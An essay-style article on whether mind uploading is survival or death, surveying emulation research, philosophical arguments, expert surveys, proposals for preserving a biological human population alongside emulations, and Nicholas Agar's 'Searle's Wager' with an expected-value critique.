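# Keeping biological humans alongside emulations in case uploading is death

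## Emulation, and how a verdict on it could be wrong

An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Making one is called uploading. Nobody has emulated a human being, but philosophers and neuroscientists have discussed the idea for decades, partly as a way to understand the brain and partly as a way to escape death. A person whose body was failing might go on living as a program. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive uploading. Even if the emulation had all of the person's memories and sincerely reported waking up after the scan, the person who was scanned might be dead.

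Whether uploading is survival or death is a private question for a single dying patient. It becomes a public one if emulation becomes cheap and reliable, because a society might then go through an emulation transition, a period in which a large share of humanity uploads or emulations come to outnumber biological humans. Such a society would have to act on a verdict, a judgment that uploading is survival or that it is death, because its laws on homicide, inheritance and medical care would all presuppose one or the other. One way to guard against a wrong verdict is to make uploading voluntary and keep a protected, self-sustaining population of biological humans. This policy is the hedge, and the biological humans who remain under it are the reserve population. What the hedge could protect against depends on what uploading is and how a verdict about it might be wrong.

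### What uploading involves

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by any means, and "emulation" for one that matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. How much detail an emulation needs is an open empirical question. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or the model may have to include hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and even individual molecules. An emulation with too little detail would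 fail to be the person for a technical reason, but the philosophical dispute is about whether a technically successful emulation would be the person.

Destructive uploading destroys the brain in order to read it. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, discuss a version in which technicians preserve the brain, cut it into sections, scan them and build the emulation from the scan. Laboratories already map animal brains in roughly this way. They fix the dead tissue chemically, slice it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Non-destructive uploading would collect the same information but leave the brain intact, so both the person and their emulation would exist afterwards. No present method comes close, since scanners that work from outside the skull cannot pick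 out single neurons. Gradual uploading would replace the brain's parts one by one, typically by swapping each neuron for a microscopic device that does the same job. The biological brain would also be gone by the end, but nobody would switch the person off at any point.

By late 2026 the most advanced work was on flies. In September an international consortium published the complete wiring map, or connectome, of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It contains 166,700 neurons, and the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Six months earlier the company Eon Systems had connected a model of about 140,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which walked towards food, groomed itself and then ate. According to the company's own account, *How the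 Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the model largely lacks learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger, and the engineers chose by hand how brain signals drive the body. After the September map appeared, hobbyists posted videos of fly connectomes playing computer games, and Mineault replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome records how many connections run between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess or fit these.

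Work on human brains is much less advanced. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses by 2025 was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, and that researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some researchers describe their projects as building a "digital twin" of the human brain. The most prominent of these projects, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), is to train a predictive model on non-invasive scans of people who watch, listen, remember and describe. The team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such a model pools data from many people to learn how human brains respond in general, so it is not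 an emulation of any of them and nobody could survive as it.

### How "uploading is survival" could be false

Even if the engineering works and the emulation behaves exactly as the person did, it might not be conscious. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, not on the program it runs, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even while running a perfect model of a brain. Functionalists, by contrast, hold that anything with the right organisation of processing has the corresponding experiences, whatever it is made of. Researchers dispute whether any test could decide between the two views. If the emulation has no experiences, uploading ends the person's stream of consciousness without starting another.

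Alternatively, the emulation might be conscious but a different person from the one who uploaded. This new person would have come into existence when the program started, with apparent memories of someone else's childhood. The person who uploaded would be dead, just as if the emulation were unconscious, but the world would contain someone with a life to lead. That difference matters a good deal when many people upload.

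There might also be no fact about whether uploading is survival. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later work on personal identity, imagined a range of cases in which new cells replace a larger and larger share of a person's cells. As Wiley and Koene recount it, he thought that for the cases in between, the question of whether the original person still exists is empty, because once we know which cells were replaced, there need be nothing further to discover. If uploading is like that, even someone who knew everything about the brain, the scan and the program could not say who survived, because the question would have no answer. This is indeterminacy, which differs from uncertainty, where there is a fact about whether uploading is survival but we do not know it.

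In *Should You Upload Your Mind?* (2023), the philosopher Sebastian Gäb thinks that whether I survive uploading has a definite answer from the first-person perspective, because my experiences either continue after the scan or stop, just as I either wake from sleep or never do. But no outward sign distinguishes the two outcomes, and we have no theory of what makes an experience mine. Parfit and Gäb therefore agree that observers could not settle the question by inspecting the emulation, but Gäb thinks they would be missing a fact and Parfit does not.

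### The case for survival

The case that a person survives uploading rests mostly on two assumptions, which Gäb sets out before he attacks the conclusion. The first is a psychological account of persons, on which I am whoever has these memories, beliefs and character traits and is linked to my past by a continuous flow of consciousness. The second is that mental states are computational, so the medium makes no difference, much as a sentence has the same content in ink, speech or Morse code. If both are true, a person survives any procedure that carries over the whole pattern.

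Gradual uploading makes this conclusion easier to accept. It is hard to believe that losing one neuron kills anybody, particularly if a device takes over its work at once, and hard to say why the next replacement should be any different. Many people who accept this still balk at destructive uploading, which seems to them to kill the patient and make a replica. Wiley and Koene argue that this combination of views is unstable. In their intermediate case, artificial neurons enter the brain, each settles beside a biological neuron and learns its behaviour, and all of them take over together when a master switch is flipped. They compare this with a destructive scan made at the same moment, from which engineers build the same artificial brain, atom for atom, some distance away. The two outcomes differ only in location, and a small change of location does not seem like the difference between life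 and death. Stretching the replacement from an instant to an hour or a decade changes only its rate. They conclude that gradual replacement and destructive scanning either both preserve the person or both fail to.

The argument would establish only that the two procedures are equivalent, and both could still be fatal. Someone who is certain that scanning kills can run the same steps in the opposite direction and conclude that gradual replacement kills too, only slowly. The reasoning also resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain makes the difference between a heap and a few grains, although there plainly is a difference. The lack of a sharp boundary between two cases does not make them alike, and Parfit's view that some intermediate questions are empty is one way to resist the inference. The argument is also limited because Wiley and Koene, to compare like with like,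 stipulate that both procedures yield the same physical network of artificial neurons. They think that software on a computer should serve just as well, but this follows from the functional theory of mind that they assume, and someone who doubts that programs are conscious will reject that step.

### The case against survival

On biological views of identity, a person is a living organism, a human animal. Eric Olson, the best-known defender of such a view, points out that each of us seems once to have been a fetus with no psychology, and could end as a patient in a permanent coma. If so, memories and character cannot be what makes someone the same individual over time. On this view, a person persists as long as the organism's life continues, through its metabolism, breathing and self-repair. An emulation has no metabolism, and uploading does not move the organism into the computer. Even if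 the emulation were conscious, it would be someone other than the person who was uploaded. The view also has an implication about brain transplants that many people find hard to accept. If surgeons moved my cerebrum, with all my memories, into another body, a biological theorist would normally have to say that I stayed behind in the original body.

A more widely shared doubt starts from the non-destructive scan. The patient gets up from the scanner and goes home, while the emulation, running on a computer, also claims to be the patient. The person who went home has not moved into the computer. As the Oxford ethics blog Practical Ethics explains for the case of one original with two successors, if both successors were numerically identical to the original (one and the same thing, not merely exactly similar), they would have to be identical to each other, and then one could not die while the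 other lived. So at most one of the two is the patient, and the one at home has the better claim. Now suppose the hospital destroys the patient's brain during the scan. The emulation has the same program, memories and origin as it would have had if the brain had survived. It is odd to suppose that it becomes the patient only because somebody else has died.

In defence of uploading, Wiley and Koene point out that gradual replacement also has non-destructive variants, so the mere possibility of a duplicate cannot show that scanning kills and replacement does not. This supports their claim that the two procedures are on a par, but it does not show that the patient survives either one. Parfit offers a deeper reply. He imagines surgeons transplanting a person's two cerebral hemispheres into two separate bodies. Neither resulting person can be identical to the original, for the reason just given,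 yet it would be strange to regard a double success as being as bad as ordinary death. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he calls Relation R, rather than identity. An emulation could have that relation to the patient whether or not a duplicate exists. A real case with the same structure is the early embryo, about one in 200 of which splits into identical twins. Practical Ethics answers the question of whether the embryo survives the split with "Yes, and also no".

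Gäb accepts that personal identity is not what matters but still arrives at doubt about emulation. He imagines a cable that makes your brain mirror all of my conscious states. You would see the flower that I see and feel what I feel about it, but the experience would be yours and not mine. If two streams of experience can match completely and still belong to different subjects, then a perfect match between the patient's mind and the emulation's does not show that the patient is there to have the emulation's experiences. This argument works only if we can make sense of a "mineness" that is independent of body, memory and character, and Parfit would have denied that we can. He and Gäb disagree about whether there is a further fact, beyond all the physical and psychological ones, about whose experiences these are.

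### What philosophers and practitioners believe

The largest body of evidence on expert opinion comes from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, in which Bourget and Chalmers gathered the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. One of these, as listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports that just over half of those who answered chose death and a little over a quarter chose survival. The question doesn't specify how quickly the brain is replaced or include reasons in the answer options. Philosophers who think emulations are unconscious and those who think they are conscious but not the original person would both have chosen "death".

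The same survey also asked about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the traveller's body and assembles a replica elsewhere out of new matter. Of the philosophers who answered, 40.1 percent called this death, 35.2 percent called it survival and 7.5 percent said there is no fact of the matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) quotes these figures. Both machines destroy an original and produce a copy, but the teletransporter's copy is flesh and blood, so the additional votes for death in the uploading case probably reflect doubt about digital minds more than doubt about copying.

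People who work on preserving the dead for later revival lean the other way. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of human bodies or brains, and 22 replied. They asked what each respondent thought of "whole brain emulation as a revival option for yourself", assuming a full emulation made as well as possible. Sixteen (73 percent) at least leaned towards expecting revival with continuity of experience, and 13 of them mostly or fully expected it. Five (23 percent) at least leaned against, four of them mostly or fully, and one was unsure. The sample is tiny and came mainly from the networks of people already committed to the field, many of whom have a personal stake in the answer, so it should not be treated as a rival authority to the philosophers. It does show that even among those with most cause to hope that uploading is survival, nearly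 a quarter at least lean towards thinking it is not.

None of this is a consensus that a society could safely rely on to reach a verdict. The majority view among philosophers that uploading is death is some reason to be less confident in survival, but more than a quarter take the other side, which is too many to ignore on a question that no experiment has yet helped answer.

### The two errors

If a society judges that uploading is survival when it is in fact death, the harm depends on who uploads. A patient with a day to live who uploads destructively loses a day at most, which is why Gäb concludes that his imagined patient should probably accept. A healthy person of thirty loses half a century, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar bases a wager against uploading on this difference. If the verdict applies to everyone, healthy people act on it, and those who have uploaded no longer raise biological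 children, the error may kill everyone. It would also be hard to notice, because the emulations would remember going into the scanner and report that all was well whether or not uploading was survival.

How bad the disaster would be also depends on why uploading is death. If emulations are conscious but are new people, everyone who uploaded has died, and minds with human memories and attachments have replaced them. One might regard that as a catastrophe for the dead and still think that something of humanity had survived. If emulations are not conscious, no one has replaced the dead, even if the emulated cities are busy.

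The opposite error is to judge that uploading is death when it is survival. Nobody is killed in this case, but people go on dying of cancer, strokes and old age, currently about sixty million a year, when each of them could have lived on. Over a century the avoidable deaths would run into the billions, yet the cautious verdict can easily seem harmless because we are used to people dying in these ways. A society can correct this error more readily than the other, since biological humans would still be there to change their minds, but not in time for those who have already died. Brain preservation might rescue some of them. The practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues put the chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025 at 62 percent on average, but they are an optimistic group, and their estimate covers only the very few people who arrange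 for preservation.

A society that applies a single verdict to everybody risks making one of these errors in full. The hedge tries to avoid this by letting people who believe that uploading is survival upload, while a reserve population stays biological in case they are wrong. But if uploading is death, the people who uploaded are dead, and if it is survival, the people who stayed will die needlessly. It is therefore unclear whether keeping both populations guards against both errors or commits a smaller version of each.

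## Proposals that leave biological humans in place

A policy of keeping some biological humans could produce a thriving country or a nursing home, and only the first would be much use if uploading turned out to be death. To insure against that mistake, an arrangement has to meet four conditions:

1. No one has to upload.
2. Enough people stay biological to sustain their own population.
3. These people have secure land, income and physical safety.
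4. They could rebuild a wholly biological civilization if uploading proved to be death.

Suppose uploading is death but nobody knows it, and nine million of a country's ten million people want to upload. If the government forces the other million to upload, perhaps by refusing hospital treatment to anyone over sixty, it kills people who were right to refuse. If it lets them stay but most are too old to have children, the country's biological population dies out within a lifetime. A younger million could sustain their numbers, but they might own little, earn less each year, sell their farms to companies that want the land for computers, and end up with nowhere to live.

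The fourth condition is easier to overlook. Suppose the million have farms, families and money, but for two generations everyone who fell seriously ill has uploaded. Then somebody shows that uploading is death. The country no longer has surgeons or medical schools, and some patients will go on uploading because they have no other treatment. A few thousand people might be enough for a population to reproduce itself, but it needs far more to train surgeons and make its own medicines.

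Writers on uploading have proposed or imagined arrangements in which biological humans remain. These arrangements differ mainly in whether territory, wealth or law is supposed to protect those humans.

### Reserving the Earth

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the most detailed settlement in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He expected robots to displace nearly all human labour by about the middle of this century. The robot companies would be immensely productive, but people without wages could not buy their products. He thought voters would solve this by taxing the companies and paying themselves pensions, with a retirement age that fell gradually towards birth. His models were the Gulf oil states, where oil money and foreign labour support the citizens, and Switzerland, which he thought prosperous enough to absorb severe internal disagreements. Robots would have no vote. Designers would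 build the law into the companies' motives, so that they would not want to cheat, and would also make them act together against any company that went rogue.

Humans have no such built-in law, and Moravec worried that someone who turned into a robot and kept adding to it could become "seriously dangerous". If governments banned these conversions, people would attempt them in secret. If governments allowed them freely, the converts might damage the planet, by accident or on purpose. His compromise lets people on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wants to go further must give up legal standing as a human being, including police protection, the subsidized income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they receive a severance payment large enough to set up a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom once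 they get there.

This arrangement easily meets the first condition, since all the pressure is on people to stay. Moravec sets no minimum population, but a rule exiling converts would probably keep a great many people at home. The arrangement also gives them a planet, an income and a police force, which is more than any other proposal gives. It is harder to judge how well they could rebuild. Earth would not rely on the emigrants for anything, so the supply of food and medicine would continue if people discovered that conversion kills. But Earth would rely on robots for almost everything, and after a few generations of retirement its people might be unable to run an industry themselves.

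Moravec also suggests that voters might allow "a small hedging of bets". One copy of a person, "psychologically modified to prefer staying", could remain on Earth while the public paid for a bolder copy to emigrate. This hedge concerns which life will turn out better, rather than whether uploading is death. Moravec takes it for granted that a person can survive the replacement of every part of their body and brain.

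Moravec's suggestion might still help if he were wrong about that, because each emigrant would leave a biological human behind. Whether the emigrant would also have survived depends on where the stay-at-home copy comes from, which Moravec does not specify. It could be the original person with altered wishes. But he also imagines robot physicians who can reconstitute living humans from digital recordings. If they made the stay-at-home copy, someone who thinks that copies are new people would conclude that the original had died and left two successors. The change of preferences is also awkward because it would maintain the reserve population by removing the desire to leave, although the person would presumably have agreed to this beforehand.

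*Sanctuary for Humans*, a more recent forum post, also proposes setting territory aside, but for a different reason. If humanity builds safe and very powerful AI, the post argues, it should wall off the Earth or the whole Solar System and reserve it for humans forever. People could then decide what to do with the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. The post compares deciding under that fear to reasoning with a gun pointed at one's head. Once safe, people might choose to fill the rest of the universe with digital people. If digital people matter as much as physical ones and need far fewer resources, that future could be thousands or millions of times better than one with biological humans alone, and the sanctuary would use up only one star system out of perhaps a septillion.

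The calculation assumes that a life in a computer is worth as much as a life in a body. If emulations are not conscious, the people in the sanctuary are the only ones left, so it would work as a hedge even though it was meant as a remedy for bias. The post proposes guaranteeing a refuge to every human now alive and reserving the land permanently, but it does not discuss how the inhabitants would earn a living or what they would need to know.

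### Living off the emulations' economy

In a 1994 article in Extropy, the economist Robin Hanson described how biological humans might get by without reserved territory. He starts from the fact that emulations are easy to copy. Suppose a contract lawyer uploads. Each copy can start work at once, with no childhood or law school to pay for, and she will agree to make another as long as she thinks it could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If even a few emulations reason this way, they will keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of one woman may make up a large share of the profession.

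Hanson pointed out that total wealth rises even as wages fall. Someone who owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend money to emulations, could stop working and still grow richer. He advised readers to prepare by buying mutual funds and property, and by finding ways to trade a fraction of their future wages for other assets. If voters demanded political action, he preferred a tax on emulations and copies to a ban, with the proceeds going to those who had lost out. He expected people who did not want to be copied in large numbers to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage", whose share of both population and wealth would shrink.

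Hanson and Moravec gave opposite advice on where emulations should live, though both wanted to prevent violence. Moravec wanted to send converts into space because they might be dangerous. Hanson argued that people seldom revolt against neighbours they work with, trade with and befriend, and that wars and uprisings are more common between groups that live apart. He therefore wanted emulations integrated as fully as possible, and thought it unwise to banish them to space or the sea or to treat them as property.

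His later book *The Age of Em* describes the world that might result. According to Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, some biological humans in that world live at the margins on income from their investments, and the others die out. The reviewer considers even this too optimistic. As a hedge, the arrangement depends heavily on luck. It forces no one to upload, but it protects only people who bought the right assets in time. It also guarantees no minimum population and gives biological humans no reason to maintain the skills needed to run an economy.

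Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, considers a wider set of futures, and Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes twelve of them. In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, humans, emulations, cyborgs (people who are part machine) and superintelligent machines coexist because everyone respects property rights. Some parts of the Earth are for humans only, and others are for machines or for both. In the egalitarian version, humans, cyborgs and emulations abolish property and guarantee one another an income, so nobody's safety depends on having invested well. Tegmark presents both as possibilities and recommends neither. Another of the twelve shows that keeping humans in existence can mean very little. An all-powerful AI looks after some people, who feel like animals in a zoo. They might live safely for thousands of years, but they could not rebuild anything without their keeper's permission.

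*An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Ulrich's article for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, describes a gentler form of dependence. Ulrich expects some people to remain biological by choice, and others because the technology is slow to reach them or too expensive. Emulations need no air, food or water, so they could mine asteroids and collect solar power in space and leave the Earth's environment alone. If the planet became too hot or too polluted, they could maintain sealed habitats for the remaining biological humans. This would be generous, but the reserve population would then rely on emulations for breathable air and be very poorly placed to rebuild without them.

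### Protection by law

Other writers would rely on rights. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama warned that radical enhancement could destroy the equality on which liberal government rests, because greatly enhanced people might dominate everyone else. The sociologist James Hughes replied that the problem is tying rights to membership of the human species. His *Humanism for Personhood* (2004) calls for a worldwide campaign to extend human rights and citizenship beyond their usual limits. He also defends each person's right to control their own body and brain, and to enhance themselves by education, genetic engineering or implants. On these principles, an emulation that was a person would be a citizen. Biological humans who did not want to upload would be citizens too, and nobody could force them to do it. But Hughes also wants everyone to have access to enhancements as soon as possible,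 and if uploading counts as an enhancement, this would tend to shrink the biological population.

Equal citizenship becomes complicated when citizens can copy themselves. The forum post *3. Uploading* proposes giving each original person one vote, which all of that person's copies must share. Take the country of ten million again, and suppose that nine million people upload and copy themselves until there are a hundred of each. If every copy could vote, the million biological citizens would have one vote in 901. Under the post's proposal they would have one in ten, which is still a minority but one that politicians would have to take seriously.

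The rule also assumes that people survive uploading, which the hedge is supposed to leave open. When somebody uploads destructively, the emulation inherits their vote and rights, which makes sense if the emulation is that person. If uploading is death, nine million votes in the example belong to new people, or to programs that experience nothing.

*3. Uploading* is unusual in its concern with how many people remain biological. It warns of a society in which biological life is only for "breeders", who have their children and then upload as soon as they can. To prevent this, it proposes removing some of the advantages of being an emulation. Governments could forbid emulations to copy themselves or run at high speed, or could allow this only on conditions such as giving up mental privacy or accepting supervision by a trustworthy AI. The author does not object to digital minds as such and thinks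 denying them rights would be unjust. He or she supports the restrictions because ordinary human selfishness, combined with superhuman abilities, would be dangerous to everyone else.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the weakest version of legal protection, in an imagined conversation with a woman living in 2099. By then, people who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with neurons, whom the woman calls "mostly original substrate humans". The law protects this minority out of reverence for where everyone else came from, much as an old building may be exempt from new regulations. They are hard to find, those without implants cannot follow what the others are talking about, and none of them does serious work. When her visitor asks whether she is really the person whose brain was scanned, she tells him that her society settled the matter at least twenty years earlier. He points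 out that she would naturally think so, having been uploaded herself, and she replies that almost everybody has, which leaves hardly anyone who could object.

The table compares the arrangements with the four conditions. "Not addressed" means that the arrangement leaves the matter open.

| Arrangement | No one has to upload | Enough people stay | Secure land, income and safety | Able to rebuild |
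|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Likely, because converts must leave Earth | All three | Partly: independent of converts, dependent on robots |
| *Sanctuary for Humans* | Yes | Likely | Land | Not addressed |
| Hanson in Extropy | Yes | No minimum, and a falling share | Income, for those who invested | Not addressed |
| Coexistence scenarios in Conn | Yes | Not addressed | Property rights or a guaranteed income | Not addressed |
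| Ulrich | Yes | Not addressed | Habitats, if emulations provide them | Unlikely |
| Hughes in *Humanism for Personhood* | Yes | Not addressed | Equal rights, no reserved land | Not addressed |
| *3. Uploading* | Yes | A stated concern | A share of votes, and limits on emulations | Not addressed |
| Kurzweil | Yes | Doubtful, since few remain by 2099 | Legal protection | Unlikely |

All eight proposals let people stay biological, but none provides for a population that could restart a civilization by itself. The gap is understandable, since hardly any of these authors were thinking about the possibility that uploading might turn out to have been a mistake.

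### What the authors wanted to protect

These writers all keep biological humans for reasons other than the possibility that uploading is death. Moravec wanted to keep the Earth safe from people who had become too powerful to control. Hanson wanted prosperity and peace during a transition he considered likely, and Hughes wanted liberty and equal citizenship. *3. Uploading* combines fairness with a fear of digital dictators, and *Sanctuary for Humans* is about thinking clearly. In Kurzweil's future, biological humans are a heritage to be respected, and in Ulrich they are mostly people who prefer to stay biological.

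Some of them plainly believe that uploading is survival. Hanson comes closer to the problem but doesn't answer it. He concedes that some people will doubt whether a brain model feels anything, but answers that the model must act as if it does, so many people will believe that it does. That is probably a good prediction, but it gives no reason to think the belief is true.

The Scientific American piece argues that emulations might have no experiences, and that if they replaced us, the most beautiful aspect of humanity could be lost forever. It treats this risk as a reason not to upload and a case for delaying the research that leads to uploading. But it acknowledges that neuroscience and brain imaging have other benefits, which may well outweigh the danger for now. Nicholas Agar also starts from the risk that uploading is death, but his wager is advice to an individual about whether to upload.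 Neither suggests that some people should upload while a protected population stays behind as insurance.

The hedge is therefore partly a reconstruction. It takes the land and pensions from Moravec and the concern about numbers from *3. Uploading*, and uses them for a purpose they were not meant to serve. Exile makes sense if converts are dangerous. But if the aim is only to have enough biological humans left should uploading prove fatal, the policy need not punish converts, and a family could reasonably ask why a dying grandmother has to leave the planet to try to survive. A fair voting rule would be worth having for either purpose, because a reserve population with no political weight could lose its land at the next election.

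### Why free choice is not enough

Hardly anyone defends forced uploading. Participants in online discussions tend to treat the idea as absurd, and some hope a universal basic income would give biological humans a long and pleasant early retirement. Letting people who distrust uploading decline it does not by itself remove the danger to humanity, because everyone might still choose to upload.

Suppose that in the country of ten million, births exactly balance ordinary deaths, and that each year 5 percent of the biological population chooses to upload. About 770,000 biological humans remain after fifty years, 59,000 after a century, and 350 after two centuries. If uploading is death, it has killed off almost the entire population, even though only consenting adults uploaded and no single departure made a noticeable difference.

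It is easy to imagine biological humans steadily choosing to upload. Tegmark thinks that if superintelligent machines arrive, the temptation to become a cyborg or an emulation will be strong. He quotes Moravec's earlier remark that a long life loses much of its point if we spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries to us in baby talk. Falling wages would add to the pressure, as would seeing friends and relatives upload and report that they were well. Each departure would also make biological life a little lonelier and services for biological humans harder to maintain, giving the next person another reason to leave.

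The age at which people upload matters as much as how many do. If everyone waited until they were eighty, the population could replace itself indefinitely, since people would already have had their children and passed on what they knew. If people typically uploaded at thirty-five, after starting a family, the population might keep its numbers but would lose most of its experienced doctors, engineers and teachers, and probably its ability to rebuild. If they uploaded at twenty, there would soon be no next generation.

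A government that wanted to keep a reserve population could pay people to stay, set a minimum age for uploading or limit the number of places each year. Payments leave the choice with the individual, though they may have to be large. Age limits and quotas would maintain the population more reliably, but they would stop some people who wanted to upload, including dying people who saw it as their only chance. How much pressure a government would need to apply depends on how attractive uploading looks to people who do not know whether they would survive it.

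## One person's bet on uploading

Nicholas Agar thinks that nobody with a good biological life ahead of them should upload destructively, even if they are fairly confident of surviving. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (2011), he leaves aside whether uploading is survival and asks what a self-interested person should do without knowing. If he is right, prudence alone would keep most people biological, and a government that wanted a reserve population would have to pressure almost nobody to stay. Otherwise, sensible people might upload in large numbers while still doubting that they would survive.

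Agar calls his argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program could make a computer think. He models it on Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is prudent, however unlikely God's existence, because the possible reward is an eternity in paradise.

### The Chinese Room and the wager

In 1980 Searle imagined himself shut in a room with an enormous rule book, written in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing, which he can't read. He looks up the characters, copies out the ones the book prescribes in response, and passes them back. His replies are so good that the people outside believe he is fluent in Chinese. Yet he doesn't understand a word, and in his view neither does the room. A computer also handles symbols by following rules, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either,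 however intelligent its answers. Earlier thought experiments had asked readers to judge a system from the outside. According to *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, Searle's new step was to put the reader inside, carrying out the procedure.

If Searle is right, an emulation has no thoughts either, and a person who uploads destructively is gone as surely as if they had been shot. If Ray Kurzweil is right that computers can think, Agar allows that uploading might feel like surgery under a general anaesthetic. The wager then runs as follows:

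1. Either Kurzweil is right, and the emulation is both conscious and the person who uploaded, or Searle is right, and it is not conscious.
2. Nobody deciding whether to upload can be certain that Searle is wrong.
3. If Searle is right, people who upload destructively die and people who refuse live.
4. People who refuse can expect long, healthy and moderately enhanced lives, so they have a great deal to lose.
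5. If Kurzweil is right, people who upload gain little more that they actually want.
6. It is therefore irrational to upload.

Agar sets out the four possible outcomes in a table:

| | Kurzweil is right: the emulation is you and is conscious | Searle is right: the emulation is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | A. You live, with the enhancements a biological brain allows, but miss greater ones. | B. You live, with the same enhancements, and escape death. |
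| **You upload and destroy your brain** | C. You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent. | D. You are dead, and an unconscious machine has replaced you. |

He means the argument to cover gradual uploading too, once electronic circuits take over from neurons as the main vehicle of a person's psychology.

The table leaves out the possibility that the emulation is conscious but is somebody else. A person might be 80 percent sure that emulations are conscious, but only 70 percent sure that a conscious emulation would be them. They would then be 56 percent sure of surviving. Leaving this possibility out makes Agar's case look weaker than it is, at least for people who care only about their own survival.

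### What a 20 percent risk implies

Agar writes that someone who is 80 percent sure that computers can think could reasonably defend that view vigorously in a philosophical debate. But he holds that a 20 percent chance that they can't, or even a smaller one, is enough to make uploading irrational.

We can check this. Let p be the credence that uploading is survival, b the value of the biological life a person would have if they refused, and c the value of their emulated life if uploading is survival. Count death as zero, so that b and c measure how much better each life is than dying now. Refusing yields b whoever is right. Uploading yields c with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is p × c. Uploading has the higher expected value when

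p × c > b.

At p = 0.8, uploading is the better bet if the emulated life would be worth more than 1.25 biological lives. Someone who expected forty more good years in a body should therefore upload if the emulated life would be worth more than fifty such years. The threshold rises to two biological lives at p = 0.5 and ten at p = 0.1. A life without ageing or disease could easily be worth a quarter more than an ordinary one, so a 20 percent risk of death does not by itself make uploading irrational. This argument depends on premises 4 and 5.

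John Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), notes that Agar has no figures to put into such a formula. Agar instead tries to show that, for the people who face the choice, death would be much worse than living and successful uploading would be little or no better than refusing. Danaher found that this strategy works for some values but could not prove that it works for all of them, and it does fail for some. Suppose p is 0.99 and an emulated life is worth 2 percent more than a biological one. Death is far worse than either life and successful uploading brings only a small gain, but the expected value of choosing to upload is 1.0098 × b, slightly more than that of refusing. Agar's argument therefore also requires substantial doubt about surviving the upload.

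### How much doubt is reasonable

In one passage Agar says that if there is room for rational disagreement, we should not treat the probability that Searle is right as zero, and the wager requires nothing more. The philosopher Neil Levy objects to this in *Searle's Wager* (2011), arguing that a principle of avoiding whatever might kill you cannot guide action because it rules out too much. Danaher's summary of the objection, carried by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), gives crossing the road as an example. Another example is the brain implants that Agar himself finds acceptable. Agar assumes that surgeons could replace one part of the brain and leave the rest of the mind intact, but there is some chance that he is wrong and that an implant would end the patient's consciousness.

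Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Danaher's *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Agar conceded that the probabilities matter and that a risk has to pass some threshold of reasonableness before it makes an action irrational. This changed little in his argument, since he had already pointed out in his 2011 article that, with no infinite reward on offer, he had to consider how likely Searle was to be right. Levy's objection defeats a version of the wager that ignores probabilities, but not one that takes them into account, because a one-in-five chance of death is far greater than the risk of crossing a road.

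Agar did not name a threshold, and no single figure would suit everybody. By the formula above, the largest risk worth taking is 1 − b/c, which is 20 percent for someone who values an emulated life at 1.25 biological ones and 50 percent for someone who values it at two.

Agar appeals to epistemic modesty to show that the risk is high enough. He argues that when people with equally good access to the facts and no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an omniscient being who offers you a bet on your core philosophical beliefs. If they are true you win a little money, and if they are false you die. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this merely restates the wager in a more general form. The bet is also a poor guide to uploading because the prize is so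 small. If winning improved your life by a thousandth, you should refuse the bet at a one in five hundred risk of death, but that is little help in deciding whether to accept a one in five risk for a much larger prize.

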